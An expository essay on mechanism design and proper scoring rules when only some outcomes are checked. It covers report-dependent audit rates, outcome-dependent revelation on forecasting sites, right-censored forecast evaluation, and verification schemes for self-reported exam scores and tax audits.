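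To make truthful reporting a best strategy, the buyer can set the payment for a sealed shipment to G(τ), where τ is the cut-off, since π can jump only where G(p) = c. At τ = 0.6, this payment is 0.76. An inspector with a belief above 0.6 expects more than 0.76 from an honest check, so she reports truthfully. One with a belief below 0.6 would expect less than 0.76 from any report that leads to a check, so she stays below the cut-off. Truthful reporting is only weakly best, however, because the buyer pays 0.76 for every report below 0.6. An inspector who believes 0.3 has no reason to prefer reporting 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.59, so the buyer can reliably learn only that her belief is below the cut-off.

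The default has to be quite accurate. If the buyer paid 0.74 instead of 0.76, inspectors with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6 would all report 0.6. If he paid 0.79, those with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 would report below the cut-off.

This method also requires a cut-off of at least 0.5, because the expected Brier score from an honest report falls as the belief rises to 0.5. Suppose τ = 0.2, so that the default is G(0.2) = 0.84. An inspector who believes 0.5 expects only 0.75 if she reports honestly and is checked, so she reports something below 0.2 to get the certain 0.84. One who believes 0.1 expects 0.90 if she reports 0.2, so she invites a check. The buyer could correct this by raising the default to 0.96 and paying a bonus of 0.6 whenever he opens a shipment and finds a fault. With the bonus, the expected payment for reporting honestly and being checked is lowest at a belief of 0.2, where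 it equals the new default, and is higher than the default at every belief above 0.2.

A buyer who only wants to open the right shipments may not need to correct the reports. In the case with a default of 0.74, he opens exactly the shipments that the inspector believes have a risk of at least 0.5, even though the cut-off is 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma use this effect deliberately. In their example, a principal wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 0.4. The agents always receive a Brier score, and approval is worth 0.09 score units to them. An agent with a 0.4 chance of success is willing to inflate its report by up to 0.3, since 0.3² = 0.09. The principal therefore approves reports of 0.7 or more, and agents with chances between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7. The approvals are the same as if the principal could see the agents' beliefs.

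Making the cut-off gradual would not recover those beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the principal can replace the jump with a steep enough ramp, such as one where the chance of approval rises from zero to one between reports of 0.55 and 0.70. But under every rule that sorts the agents perfectly, those with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 still send the same report. That doesn't matter to a principal who only wants to decide whom to approve, but it does to anyone else who reads 0.7 as a probability.

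### Firms just below the line

Tax authorities often apply cut-offs of this kind to company size. In *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) used confidential US tax and audit records to study firms with close to $10 million in reported assets. The audit rate was higher just above the $10 million cut-off than just below it, by 7.5 percentage points in 2002 and 2003 and by 13.7 points in 2004 and 2005. They found little sign of firms gathering below the cut-off in the earlier period, but in the later period firms near it reduced their reported assets by about $500,000, or 5%.

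The tax authority also introduced a new disclosure form in 2004, with the same $10 million threshold, so firms might have been avoiding the form instead of the audits. To test this, DeBacker and colleagues looked at S corporations, whose shareholders pay the tax on their profits. These firms had to file the form from 2006 but did not cluster below the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the authority generally monitors S corporations much less. Stronger evidence comes from the main group of firms, whose reported assets varied with the audit gap from year to year. Each additional percentage point in the gap was associated with a further fall of about 0.37% in reported assets.

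Under-reporting assets does not directly reduce a firm's tax bill, and DeBacker and colleagues found no evidence that the firms below the line claimed more aggressive tax positions. These firms seem to have wanted to avoid the audit itself, much like an inspector under the loss form, who can only lose from being checked.

In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found similar behaviour in Spain, where firms clustered just below €6 million in reported revenue, the threshold for stricter monitoring. The firms' motives are harder to separate here, since reporting less revenue can also lower their taxes. The clustering was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, which suggests that firms worry more about monitoring when the authority has more evidence to find.

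None of these firms received a proper score, so the studies cannot confirm the size of the distortions calculated above. Unlike the inspector, who can change only her report, a firm can change its actual size. But the studies show that organizations respond to a difference in the chance of a check, even when a check is far from certain on either side of the line.

### A default that rises with the report

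So far the buyer has paid the same amount for every sealed shipment. If the default is instead a function d(r) of the report, the slope at the truth becomes

π′(p) · (G(p) − d(p)) + (1 − π(p)) · d′(p).

The second term is the gain from claiming a larger default when no check happens. Cancelling this gain may now require a check rate that changes with the report.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat analyse such a case in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*. Students report their own scores on a home exam, and a teacher can retest some of them. Each student wants the highest possible grade. Suppose the teacher gives unchecked students the grade they report, r, plus a constant Z. A checked student with a retest score of s gets 2sr − r², a proper score whose expected value is highest when r equals her average performance, t. If checked, an honest student expects a grade of t²,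 which is at most t, so she would rather not be checked.

Their Proposition B.1 states that this scheme is truthful only if the teacher checks everybody. When Z = 0, this is correct. The condition above requires the check rate to satisfy

π′(t) = (1 − π(t)) / (t − t²).

For a very weak student, t² and t are both close to zero, so she loses almost nothing from a check if she is honest. The check rate would have to rise impossibly fast to stop her from exaggerating. The only solution that is a valid probability at every t is π = 1.

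The proposition fails for positive values of Z, which it is also meant to cover. With Z = 2, the teacher could check a student who reports r with probability 1 − ((2 − r)/(2 + 2r))^(1/3), which rises from zero for a report of 0 to 37% for a report of 1. Substituting this probability into the expected grade shows that the truth is every student's unique best report. This works because Z is large enough that even the weakest student has something to lose from a check.

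It also gives a student who knows nothing a grade of 2 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. As Z falls towards zero, the required check rate for any report above zero rises towards 1, so the teacher can check less often only by inflating the grades. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat wanted grades close to the students' real competence, and their working mechanisms adjust the payments to checked and unchecked students together.

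## When the outcome changes the chance of being revealed

A buyer who ignores the inspector's reports when he decides what to open can still distort them. Suppose he opens shipments when the factory floor complains, and faulty parts cause more complaints than sound ones. He learns the outcome of a faulty shipment with probability π₁ and of a sound one with probability π₀, and pays a constant c for every shipment he leaves sealed. Report-independence holds but outcome-independence fails. An inspector with belief p expects

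q = pπ₁ / (pπ₁ + (1 − p)π₀).

Suppose that p = 0.2, π₁ = 0.9 and π₀ = 0.3. The two weights are 0.18 and 0.24, so she reports 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43, for a shipment that she thinks is 20% likely to be faulty. Her reported odds are the odds she believes multiplied by π₁/π₀, which is 3 here, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. With the same ratio, she would report about 0.03 if she believed 0.01, and 0.75 if she believed 0.5.

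Every strictly proper rule and every constant default payment lead to the same report here, whereas the size of the distortion varied with both when the check rate depended on the report. Opening fewer shipments doesn't change the report either, as long as the ratio of the two rates stays the same, so rates of 0.09 and 0.03 also give 0.43. If the buyer learns only about faulty shipments, π₀ is zero and q is 1 for every belief above zero, so even an inspector who thinks a fault is very unlikely does best to report that it is certain.

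### Two repairs

A buyer who knows π₁ and π₀ can correct the payment by dividing the score by π₁ when he learns that a shipment was faulty and by π₀ when he learns that it was sound. This is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. The revelation probabilities cancel, so the inspector's expected payment is p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0) plus a constant, and she does best by reporting 0.2. In the example, he pays 1.11 times the ordinary score for a faulty shipment and 3.33 times for a sound one. Only the ratio matters for her incentives, so he could also pay the full score for sound shipments and a third of it for faulty ones.

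Alternatively, he can leave the payment alone, expect her to report q, and convert her report back into a belief:

p = rπ₀ / (rπ₀ + (1 − r)π₁).

A report of 3/7 becomes 0.2 again.

The two repairs are equally sensitive to mistakes about the ratio. If the buyer thinks it is 2 and the inspector correctly thinks it is 3, he ends up with odds that are 1.5 times what they should be, or a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.2. With weighting, the inspector only has to think about the shipment, provided she trusts the weights, whereas conversion requires her to work out q. She may find this natural if she has learned mainly from opened shipments, since q is the fault rate she has seen there.

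Neither repair works if π₀ is zero. Suppose the buyer hears about faults only from customers, who return 90% of faulty shipments and no sound ones. He could open a random 5% of the shipments that nobody returns. This raises π₀ to 0.05 and π₁ to 0.905, which makes both repairs possible, but weighting requires him to pay 20 times the ordinary score for each sound shipment he opens.

### Void questions

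Sometimes the person asking wants the conditional belief. The forecasting site Metaculus lets users link two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child, and asks for the probability that the child resolves yes under each answer to the parent. In its example, the parent is whether it rains today and the child is whether it rains tomorrow. If it rains today, the site annuls the forecast that assumed no rain today and never scores it.

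Suppose a forecaster gives rain today a 30% chance, and rain tomorrow a 60% chance if it rains today and 20% if it doesn't. Scoring each conditional forecast only when its condition occurs gives her a reason to report 60% and 20%, the probabilities she was asked for. Her overall probability of rain tomorrow follows from these and her forecast for today: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. A further problem arises when someone uses conditional forecasts to decide which condition to bring about.

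The conditional belief misleads readers of the forecast when the condition is an accident they don't have in mind. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, for instance because an expected data source has disappeared, and annuls it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Neither kind of question is scored. Suppose a question asks whether a company's sales will exceed a target, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 50%. If companies that miss their targets stop publishing sales figures 40% of the time, while those that succeed always publish, her best report is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. A reader would take this for the chance that sales exceed the target. The question's author could avoid the problem by stating in advance that the question resolves "no" if the company publishes nothing. Every outcome would then be scored, and her best report would be 50%.

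In the extreme case, a question can resolve "yes" but has no workable route to "no". Whether an official secretly took a bribe might be an example, since evidence could prove that he did but could hardly prove that he didn't. Here π₀ = 0, so the best report is 100%. Metaculus warns that when the only realistic results are "yes" and annulment, forecasters have bad incentives unless the site annuls the question. But if the site annuls it even when evidence of a bribe appears, forecasters have no more incentive to be accurate than to exaggerate.

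Metaculus demands stronger evidence for complaints about a closed question if nobody raised the issue while it was open. This makes it harder for forecasters to get a question annulled over its wording once they know the outcome. They still have to guess how staff will handle hard cases, because Metaculus's competition rules leave final resolutions to its sole discretion.

### Deadlines

Deadlines can make revelation depend on the outcome even when nobody chooses what to reveal. If the question is whether a supplier will go bankrupt within 12 months, a bankruptcy settles it immediately, but nobody can confirm a "no" until the year ends. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of bankruptcy is 20%, spread evenly over the year, and a site grades her after three months. She gives a 5% chance that the question will have resolved "yes" by then and a 95% chance that it will still be open.

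If the site drops open questions, π₁ is 0.25 and π₀ is zero, so her best report is 100%. If it grades a random half of its questions after three months and the rest at the deadline, π₁ is 0.625 and π₀ is 0.5, so her best report is about 24%. If it counts open questions as "no", her report is too low, at 5%, because she is effectively forecasting bankruptcy within three months.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, describes how the same selection misleads people who evaluate forecasts. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next 30 years. In 2019, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was less than 10%. Looking only at earthquakes that have happened makes the forecasts seem too low, because areas without one can't be scored as "no" until 2038. Even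 a few early resolutions can cause a noticeable bias. On Metaculus, 35 among 2,018 events raised the observed frequency of "yes" by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann recommends excluding every forecast whose scheduled date has not passed, even if its outcome is already known.

A forecaster who knows how the questions were selected can exploit this. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the forecast, the answer must be "yes", because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040. Other questions can be resolved early only if the answer is "no". Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster told in 2025 that the question had been resolved could deduce that she had not, since she would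 have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters could deduce the answers in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset for testing language models, and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which people could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test.

Even if the site eventually scores every question, a forecaster's impatience can have the same effect as leaving some unscored. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits. He expected many points if it resolved "yes", but it could only resolve "no" several years later, when he thought he would probably no longer care. A forecaster who believes 10% and values a late "no" score half as much as an early "yes" score does best by reporting 18%.

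Such impatience is difficult to measure. Comparing forecasts of events that happened soon with forecasts of events that took longer introduces a bias, because the first group will contain many events that came earlier than forecasters honestly expected. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against this comparison and excludes 35 events to avoid the bias.

### Early resolution on forecasting sites

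Many sites let people update their forecasts and average the scores over time. This creates another way for an early "yes" to count too much. Sempere and Lawsen examined Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which averaged a forecaster's Brier losses over the period until the question resolved. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks make up her whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Her expected loss is

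0.1 · (1 − r)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · r²,

which is smallest at r = 0.74. This is the conditional-belief formula again, with weights of 1 and 2/52 in place of π₁ and π₀.

The distortion is larger when the question could resolve earlier. Sempere and Lawsen also consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and give a best report of 99.86%. But they entered 1% as 1 in their formula. The correct figure is 88%, which is still far above the actual 1% chance.

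As evidence from practice, they show that forecasters initially gave a higher probability than simple models suggest to Thailand's prime minister leaving office by a certain date. This is only one question, and they don't think the forecasters exaggerated deliberately. Good Judgment told them that it had reported the flaw during the US government tournament where its methods became known, but other participants voted against fixing it. Good Judgment's in-house platform uses a proper rule.

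The solution is to set the weight of each day in advance. Two weeks of a year-long question then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) mentioned a fix for how early resolutions were treated. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site now scores the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero and includes it in the average. Only a "yes" can come early on a question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, so without this rule a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering her forecast later. The drawback is that someone who correctly predicts an early event may get a surprisingly small score.

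Forecasters sometimes ask Metaculus to move the closing date back to just before the event, so that the empty period disappears. Metaculus allows this only if the answer doesn't depend on when the event happens. Moving the date would be harmless for a question about who will win the next election, if the election date is unknown and doesn't affect the winner. But for a question about whether there will be an election before 2030, it would again give extra weight to an early "yes".

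Prediction markets can also settle questions early. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, the voters who resolve Polymarket's markets tend to settle them early once the outcome is overwhelmingly clear, for example when the price is near 99.8%. If voters rely on the price, traders' forecasts influence when a question ends, so report-independence may also fail.

### Scoring "not yet"

If a supplier is still in business after three months, a site that grades forecasts at that point can score the forecast on the supplier's survival so far instead of dropping the case. The site asks the forecaster for the probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃ of bankruptcy in each of the first three months, which leaves r₄ = 1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃ for no bankruptcy by the end of month 3. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whichever of the four results occurred.

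If her beliefs are p₁ to p₄, all above zero, she expects Σ pₖ ln rₖ. Since ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the difference between this and the truthful payment satisfies

Σ pₖ ln rₖ − Σ pₖ ln pₖ = Σ pₖ ln(rₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σ pₖ(rₖ/pₖ − 1) = Σ rₖ − Σ pₖ = 0.

Any report other than the truth therefore lowers her expected payment. The proof works because the site always learns which of the four results occurred, so the revelation probability is 1.

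Dropping the unresolved cases removes the fourth term from the forecaster's expected payment. If she believes that each month has a 1/60 chance of bankruptcy, she then does best by reporting one-third for each of the three months and zero for survival. If the fourth term were restored, her payment for that report would be minus infinity whenever the supplier survived.

This method needs a forecast for each period, since a single 12-month probability doesn't show how much of the risk falls in the first three months. Lehmann recommends collecting such forecasts from the start. If the Geological Survey had published a probability for each year, people could already evaluate its forecasts for the years that have passed. But the score at month 3 gives a forecaster no reason to divide the remaining probability truthfully among later months.

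### What a fixed horizon can reveal

Statisticians call an event time *right-censored* when they know only that it lies beyond some cut-off. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, study the case in which every forecast has the same cut-off. Such censoring is common at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where they work. The Bureau's river forecasts extend seven days ahead, and in over 81% of the forecasting rounds they examined, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within that time.

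They simulated 10,000 products with random failure times and compared several imaginary forecasters. Two of them had the same detailed information about each product, but one used it correctly and the other predicted failures too early. The scores below are average losses under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), so lower is better. The CRPS adds up the Brier losses for predicting whether a product will have failed by each possible date.

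| Scoring method | Correct forecaster | Forecaster who predicts too early |
|---|---|---|
| Only products that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| Survival-CRPS, cut-off at 2 months | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| CRPS up to 6 months only | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| CRPS up to 12 months only | 0.479 | 0.558 |

Scoring only the products that failed ranks the wrong forecaster higher. The survival-CRPS, an earlier method that includes surviving products but scores them only up to the cut-off, has the same problem. For products that fail before the cut-off, it also adds up losses at later dates, which rewards forecasters for predicting that few products will last much beyond the cut-off. Surviving products aren't scored at those later dates, so they don't offset this reward. Stopping the sum at the cut-off for every product fixes the problem. Each remaining date then involves a yes-or-no question, whether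 the product has failed by that date, and everyone knows the answer by the cut-off.

Taggart and colleagues prove that proper scores of this kind can elicit the whole distribution up to the cut-off. These scores can also elicit a median or any other quantile, such as the date by which a product has a 90% chance of having failed. If the quantile lies beyond the cut-off, the score elicits only that fact. The same holds for each end of a quantile-based prediction interval.

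No score can elicit the mean in general, even when the mean lies before the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 12 months, and a product has an 80% chance of failing at month 2. One forecaster believes that it will otherwise fail at month 20, so her mean is 5.6 months. Another believes that it will otherwise fail at month 30, so her mean is 7.6 months. Both expect an 80% chance of seeing a failure at month 2 and a 20% chance of seeing no failure by month 12. If the payment depends only on what is visible by then, any given answer has the same expected reward for both forecasters, so the payment can't make 5.6 the only best answer for one and 7.6 the only best answer for the other. This problem doesn't arise for their medians, which are both 2 months.

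### Random cut-offs

In medical studies, the cut-off often varies from patient to patient because people move away, leave hospital or join at different times. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) applies each patient's cut-off to both the forecast and the outcome before scoring the forecast. If a patient has the event, researchers may never learn when they would otherwise have lost track of her, so the method averages the score over the cut-offs that remain possible. This averaging doesn't change the log score. If the event happens in month t, the score is the logarithm of the probability forecast for that month, and if the patient drops out after month t, it is the logarithm of the probability forecast for a later event.

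This makes truthful forecasts optimal if the event time is independent of the cut-off, given the information on file about a patient. The assumption plays the same role as outcome-independence. Suppose half of a buyer's machines run day and night, and 60% of these fail in their second month. The other half run lightly, and 20% of these fail in their second month. No machine fails earlier, so the overall risk is 40%. Half of the owners of heavily used machines stop sending in records after the first month, and all other owners continue. A forecaster who doesn't know how heavily each machine runs then does best by reporting a risk of one-third, because the records contain too few of the machines most likely to fail. If she and the buyer both know how heavily each machine runs, she can truthfully report 60% for the heavily used machines and 20% for the others.

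Cut-off times can depend on the outcome even when they are recorded. Jonkers and colleagues forecast kidney injury in intensive care, where discharge or death ends the observation. The hospital records include when each patient left, but how ill a patient is may affect both the risk of injury and the time of leaving. If the predictors don't capture this, the forecasts may be wrong about what would have happened after patients left, and we generally can't tell by how much from the data alone.

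Positivity matters here too, because the score can reveal the distribution only up to times that some patients have a chance of reaching under observation. A study that follows everyone for at most two years cannot test a forecast of five-year risk without further assumptions.

The adjustment for censoring also has to be the same for every forecast. Some earlier methods calculate the weight of a censored case from the forecast being scored, which lets a forecaster influence how much each outcome counts. Jonkers and colleagues tested such methods in four simulated settings, comparing the true distribution with four false ones in each. Several of these methods ranked the true distribution second in some settings, and three ranked it last in one setting. When the weights came from the censoring process, the true distribution ranked first in all four settings.

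## Payments that restore truthful reporting

A check rate that rises with the report distorts forecasts if the buyer pays ordinary scores for the shipments he opens. But if he knows the check rate for every report, he can adjust the payments to cancel the distortion.

He starts with any strictly proper rule T(r, y) and any default payment B(r), which may depend on the report. For a sealed shipment he pays B(r), and for an opened one he pays

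[T(r, y) − (1 − π(r)) · B(r)] / π(r).

Whatever the shipment contains, the inspector gets the second amount with probability π(r) and the first with probability 1 − π(r). Her average payment is

T(r, y) − (1 − π(r)) · B(r) + (1 − π(r)) · B(r) = T(r, y).

She therefore expects the same payment as if the buyer opened every shipment and paid T, so the truth is her only best report. The payment for an opened shipment can also be written as B(r) + (T(r, y) − B(r))/π(r). This is the default payment plus the difference between the score and the default, divided by π(r) to make up for the shipments that are not opened.

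When B = 0, the formula is the inverse-probability weighting used earlier to correct for outcome-dependent checks. Zhou and colleagues apply it to audits whose rates are set in advance, and some decision markets apply it using the probability of each action.

Suppose π(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r. If the buyer paid the ordinary Brier reward for opened shipments and nothing for sealed ones, an inspector who believes the probability is 0.3 would report 0.64. The table shows the corrected payments for two defaults.

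| Report | Check rate | Default 0: paid if faulty / sound | Default 0.75: paid if faulty / sound | Expected payment at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.73 / 3.81 | −1.40 / 1.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 1.34 / 2.39 | 0.12 / 1.17 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 / 1.50 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 1.34 / 0.26 | 1.07 / −0.01 | 0.43 |

The expected payments are the same for both defaults, and the same as when the buyer sees every outcome.

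The correction also preserves the inspector's incentive to read the paperwork. Suppose she would report 0.3 without reading it, and either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, after reading it. Reading it then raises her expected payment by 0.04, from 0.79 to 0.83. If the buyer opened a random fifth of the shipments and paid unweighted scores, reading it would raise her expected payment by only 0.008.

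Every truthful scheme with a known check rate fits this formula. Suppose the buyer pays A(r, y) for opened shipments and B(r) for sealed ones, and let T(r, y) be the average of the two, weighted by the chance of a check. The inspector's expected payment is her expected score under T, so the scheme is truthful exactly when T is proper. Solving the definition of T for A gives the formula. Frongillo and Kash prove that a scoring rule is proper if, for every belief, the truthful report has a higher expected score than all nearby reports, so a designer doesn't need to compare it with distant reports.

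### Reports that nobody checks

The formula fails where π(r) is zero, because the buyer then pays B(r) whatever the shipment contains. Suppose he never checks reports of 0.1 or 0.2. If one pays more, inspectors with either belief will prefer it. If they pay the same, an inspector who believes 0.1 has no reason to report 0.1 rather than 0.2. A strictly proper scheme can therefore include at most one report that the buyer never checks.

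The report that goes unchecked must also have the lowest expected payment. Any inspector could send it and collect the default for certain, so inspectors with other beliefs must expect more from telling the truth. The unchecked report is therefore at the minimum of G. For the Brier reward, this minimum is at 0.5, which doesn't suit a buyer who would rather leave the safest shipments unchecked. He can move it to any probability τ by adding to T a bonus of 1 − 2τ for faulty shipments, because the bonus adds a linear term to G.

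A bonus of 1 moves the bottom to zero, and after subtracting a fixed fee of 1, the expected truthful score is p². The buyer can now open each shipment with a probability equal to the report, the same rule that earlier pushed an inspector who believed 0.5 to report either 0.86 or zero. If he chooses B(r) = r, the formula gives three simple payments: r for a sealed shipment, 1 for an opened shipment that is faulty, and −1 for an opened shipment that is sound. The inspector expects

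r · (2p − 1) + (1 − r) · r = 2pr − r²,

which is highest at r = p.

There is also a limit on how rarely the buyer can check the other reports. Whatever default he chooses, his payments for faulty and sound shipments differ by

[T(r, 1) − T(r, 0)] / π(r) = G′(r)/π(r).

If no two payments may differ by more than M, he has to check each report r with probability at least |G′(r)|/M. In the three-payment scheme, G′(r) = 2r and M = 2, so the lowest possible check rate for that score is r.

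### Students who report their own marks

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* describes almost the same scheme for students who report their own home-exam scores and want high grades. The teacher wants accurate grades with as few retests as possible, and an honest student's expected grade must be at least the grade they deserve.

In the mechanism that Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat call Linear Verification, the teacher retests a student who reports t̂ with probability t̂. Her grade is 2s − 3/4 if she scores s on the retest, and 1/4 + t̂ if she avoids one. These are the inspector's three payments plus a quarter, except that s can be any number between 0 and 1. To derive them, take T(t̂, s) = 1/4 + 2st̂ − t̂² and B(t̂) = 1/4 + t̂. The formula gives

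[1/4 + 2st̂ − t̂² − (1 − t̂)(1/4 + t̂)] / t̂ = 2s − 3/4.

Noise in the retest score s does not affect her best report, because T is linear in s and so only her average performance t matters. If she is honest, her expected grade is 1/4 + t², which exceeds t by (t − 1/2)². The excess is zero when t is 1/2 and rises to 1/4 when t is 0 or 1. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher retests half the class and the average excess is 1/12.

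Their Polynomial Verification mechanism brings grades closer to competence. The teacher chooses a whole number κ and a fraction θ, and retests with probability x = θ · t̂^(1/κ). An honest student expects

t^(1 + 1/κ) + C, where C = κ^κ / (κ + 1)^(κ + 1).

As κ grows, this approaches t. Lowering θ reduces the number of retests without changing the expected grade. The student gets

C + (1 + 1/κ)s/θ − 1/(κθ^(κ+1)) if retested, and C + (x + x² + … + x^κ)/(κθ^(κ+1)) if not.

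The paper's main text misplaces θ in the second grade, but the version in its proof satisfies the identity. With κ = θ = 1, the mechanism reduces to Linear Verification.

With κ = 2 and θ = 0.5, the teacher retests only a third of an evenly spread class, and the average excess falls to about 0.05. But an honest student who always gets full marks is equally likely to receive a grade of −0.85 or 3.15. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat conjecture that if grades cannot be negative, no mechanism with noisy retests does better than a mixture of retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

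### Checks that can prove a lie

If a retest shows a student's competence exactly, the teacher can punish a false report directly. Economists have long studied such schemes. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), in 1979 Townsend analysed loans in which verifying the borrower's return is costly, and in 1987 Border and Sobel studied how to choose payments and audit probabilities together so that people don't under-report their wealth.

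Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat find the best scheme of this kind for their students. The teacher chooses a cut-off γ and a lowest possible grade −ξ. Anyone who reports γ or less gets γ without a retest. He retests higher reports with probability

(t̂ − γ)/(t̂ + ξ).

An honest student keeps the grade she reported, and a liar who is retested gets −ξ. A student who falsely reports t̂ above the cut-off therefore expects t̂ − (t̂ − γ) = γ, where t̂ − γ is the expected loss from a retest. Every student can get at least γ by reporting honestly, so nobody gains by lying.

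No other truthful scheme that respects the lowest grade and never underpays honest students improves on this trade-off. In any such scheme, let γ be the most that a liar can expect when liars get the lowest grade. Honest students must expect at least γ, so the weakest get at least as much undeserved credit as under the cut-off scheme. A student who avoids a retest must get at least what she reported, in case she was honest. The teacher must therefore retest each report above γ at least as often as the formula requires to hold liars to γ.

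Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat apply the formula to US incomes in 2013. A taxpayer's grade is the share of income she keeps, and anyone caught cheating loses their whole income. With a cut-off of 0.6, auditing 30% of the population would give everyone the right tax bill, because nobody in the data owed more than 40% of their income. Raising the cut-off to 0.75, which caps the tax rate at 25%, would reduce audits to 14.6% and let people keep an extra 0.3% of their income on average. With the 2022 score distribution for the SAT, a US college admissions test, a teacher could retest 20% of students and keep the average excess below 5%. They calculated these figures from the distributions and did not test the scheme on people.

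The teacher can set each student's cut-off from the other students' reports, so no student's report affects her own cut-off. This way, he doesn't need to know the distribution in advance. With n students, the average excess is at most 1/n above his target, and he needs no additional retests.

If the teacher knows exactly how many students there are at each level of competence, he may not need any retests. He retests everyone who reported the highest level that has more reports than students. In the only equilibrium, everyone is honest and nobody takes a retest. The limit of one unchecked report does not apply, because it assumes that the chance of a check depends only on the student's own report. Here a lie also changes that chance by making the count wrong. A teacher would rarely have such exact knowledge, and Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat call this a toy mechanism.

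*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) derives the same kind of check rate for people who claim public benefits. If a claim pays b and a proven lie costs the claimant f, an authority can limit the expected gain from a false claim to u by auditing with probability (b − u)/f. The students' cut-off scheme is the case where b = t̂, f = t̂ + ξ and u = γ.

Unlike the students' model, the auditing model assumes that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the authority. In one example, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2 and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Auditing exactly a quarter of high claims leaves people with low entitlements indifferent, so the model assumes they lie. Any higher rate makes them honest, so there is no lowest rate that works. The cut-off scheme for students has the same problem, because a student with competence below γ expects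 γ whether she is honest or tells any lie. The teacher could give her a reason not to exaggerate by retesting slightly more often than the formula requires.

Das and colleagues also consider an authority that sets its audit rates after seeing how many people make each claim. If there are so many people that no single claim changes these totals, then under one further assumption, waiting to see them brings no benefit.

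The size of the penalty can depend on when the check happens. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, point out that a planner who checks a claim before handing over a resource can withhold it from a liar, while one who checks afterwards may be unable to take it back. The planner in their model cannot charge money either, so he uses audit results to punish people in later rounds. The expected number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

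### Why fines do not work for forecasts

All these schemes need a check that separates liars from honest people. In *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) use a check that reveals only whether a person lied, and the only penalty is to ignore the liar's report. For example, a planner who wants to place a facility midway between the two outermost residents of a street only has to verify those two addresses. If an address is false, he discards it and checks the next outermost resident.

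A single outcome cannot refute a forecast in this way unless the forecast is exactly zero or one. If the inspector reports 0.3 and the shipment turns out faulty, she may still have been honest. A fine that sometimes falls on liars who report a number between zero and one will also sometimes fall on an honest inspector who reports the same number, so the buyer has to treat the fine as part of the inspector's score and make sure that the whole payment is proper.

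*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) assumes that an audit can discover a misreported forecast, with a probability that rises with the gap between report and belief. The paper measures this gap by a *Bregman divergence*, the vertical distance between a convex curve and one of its tangents. For the curve x², an expert who believes p, reports r and faces a fine of c expects to lose c(r − p)². Paying her c times the Brier score produces exactly the same expected loss from a misreport. The payment depends only on her report and the outcome, so it does not require an auditor to discover her belief, which seems hard to do.

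With many forecasts, the buyer could fine the inspector if her record looks suspicious. Suppose he opens 100 shipments that she reported at 0.3, and fines her if more than 40 are faulty. If her reports are honest and the outcomes are independent, her chance of a fine is about 1 in 100. If she believes 0.35 each time but reports 0.3, the chance is still only about 1 in 8. A lower threshold would catch more small lies but would also fine honest inspectors more often.

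### The price of rare checks

Under the corrected payments, rare checks do not change the inspector's average pay, but they make it more erratic. The variance of her payment is

Var(T) + E[(T − B)²] · (1 − π)/π.

When the default is zero, this equals Zhou and colleagues' formula, E[T²]/π − (E[T])², which grows roughly in proportion to 1/π as checks become rare. In experiments with language models, they also measured this increase.

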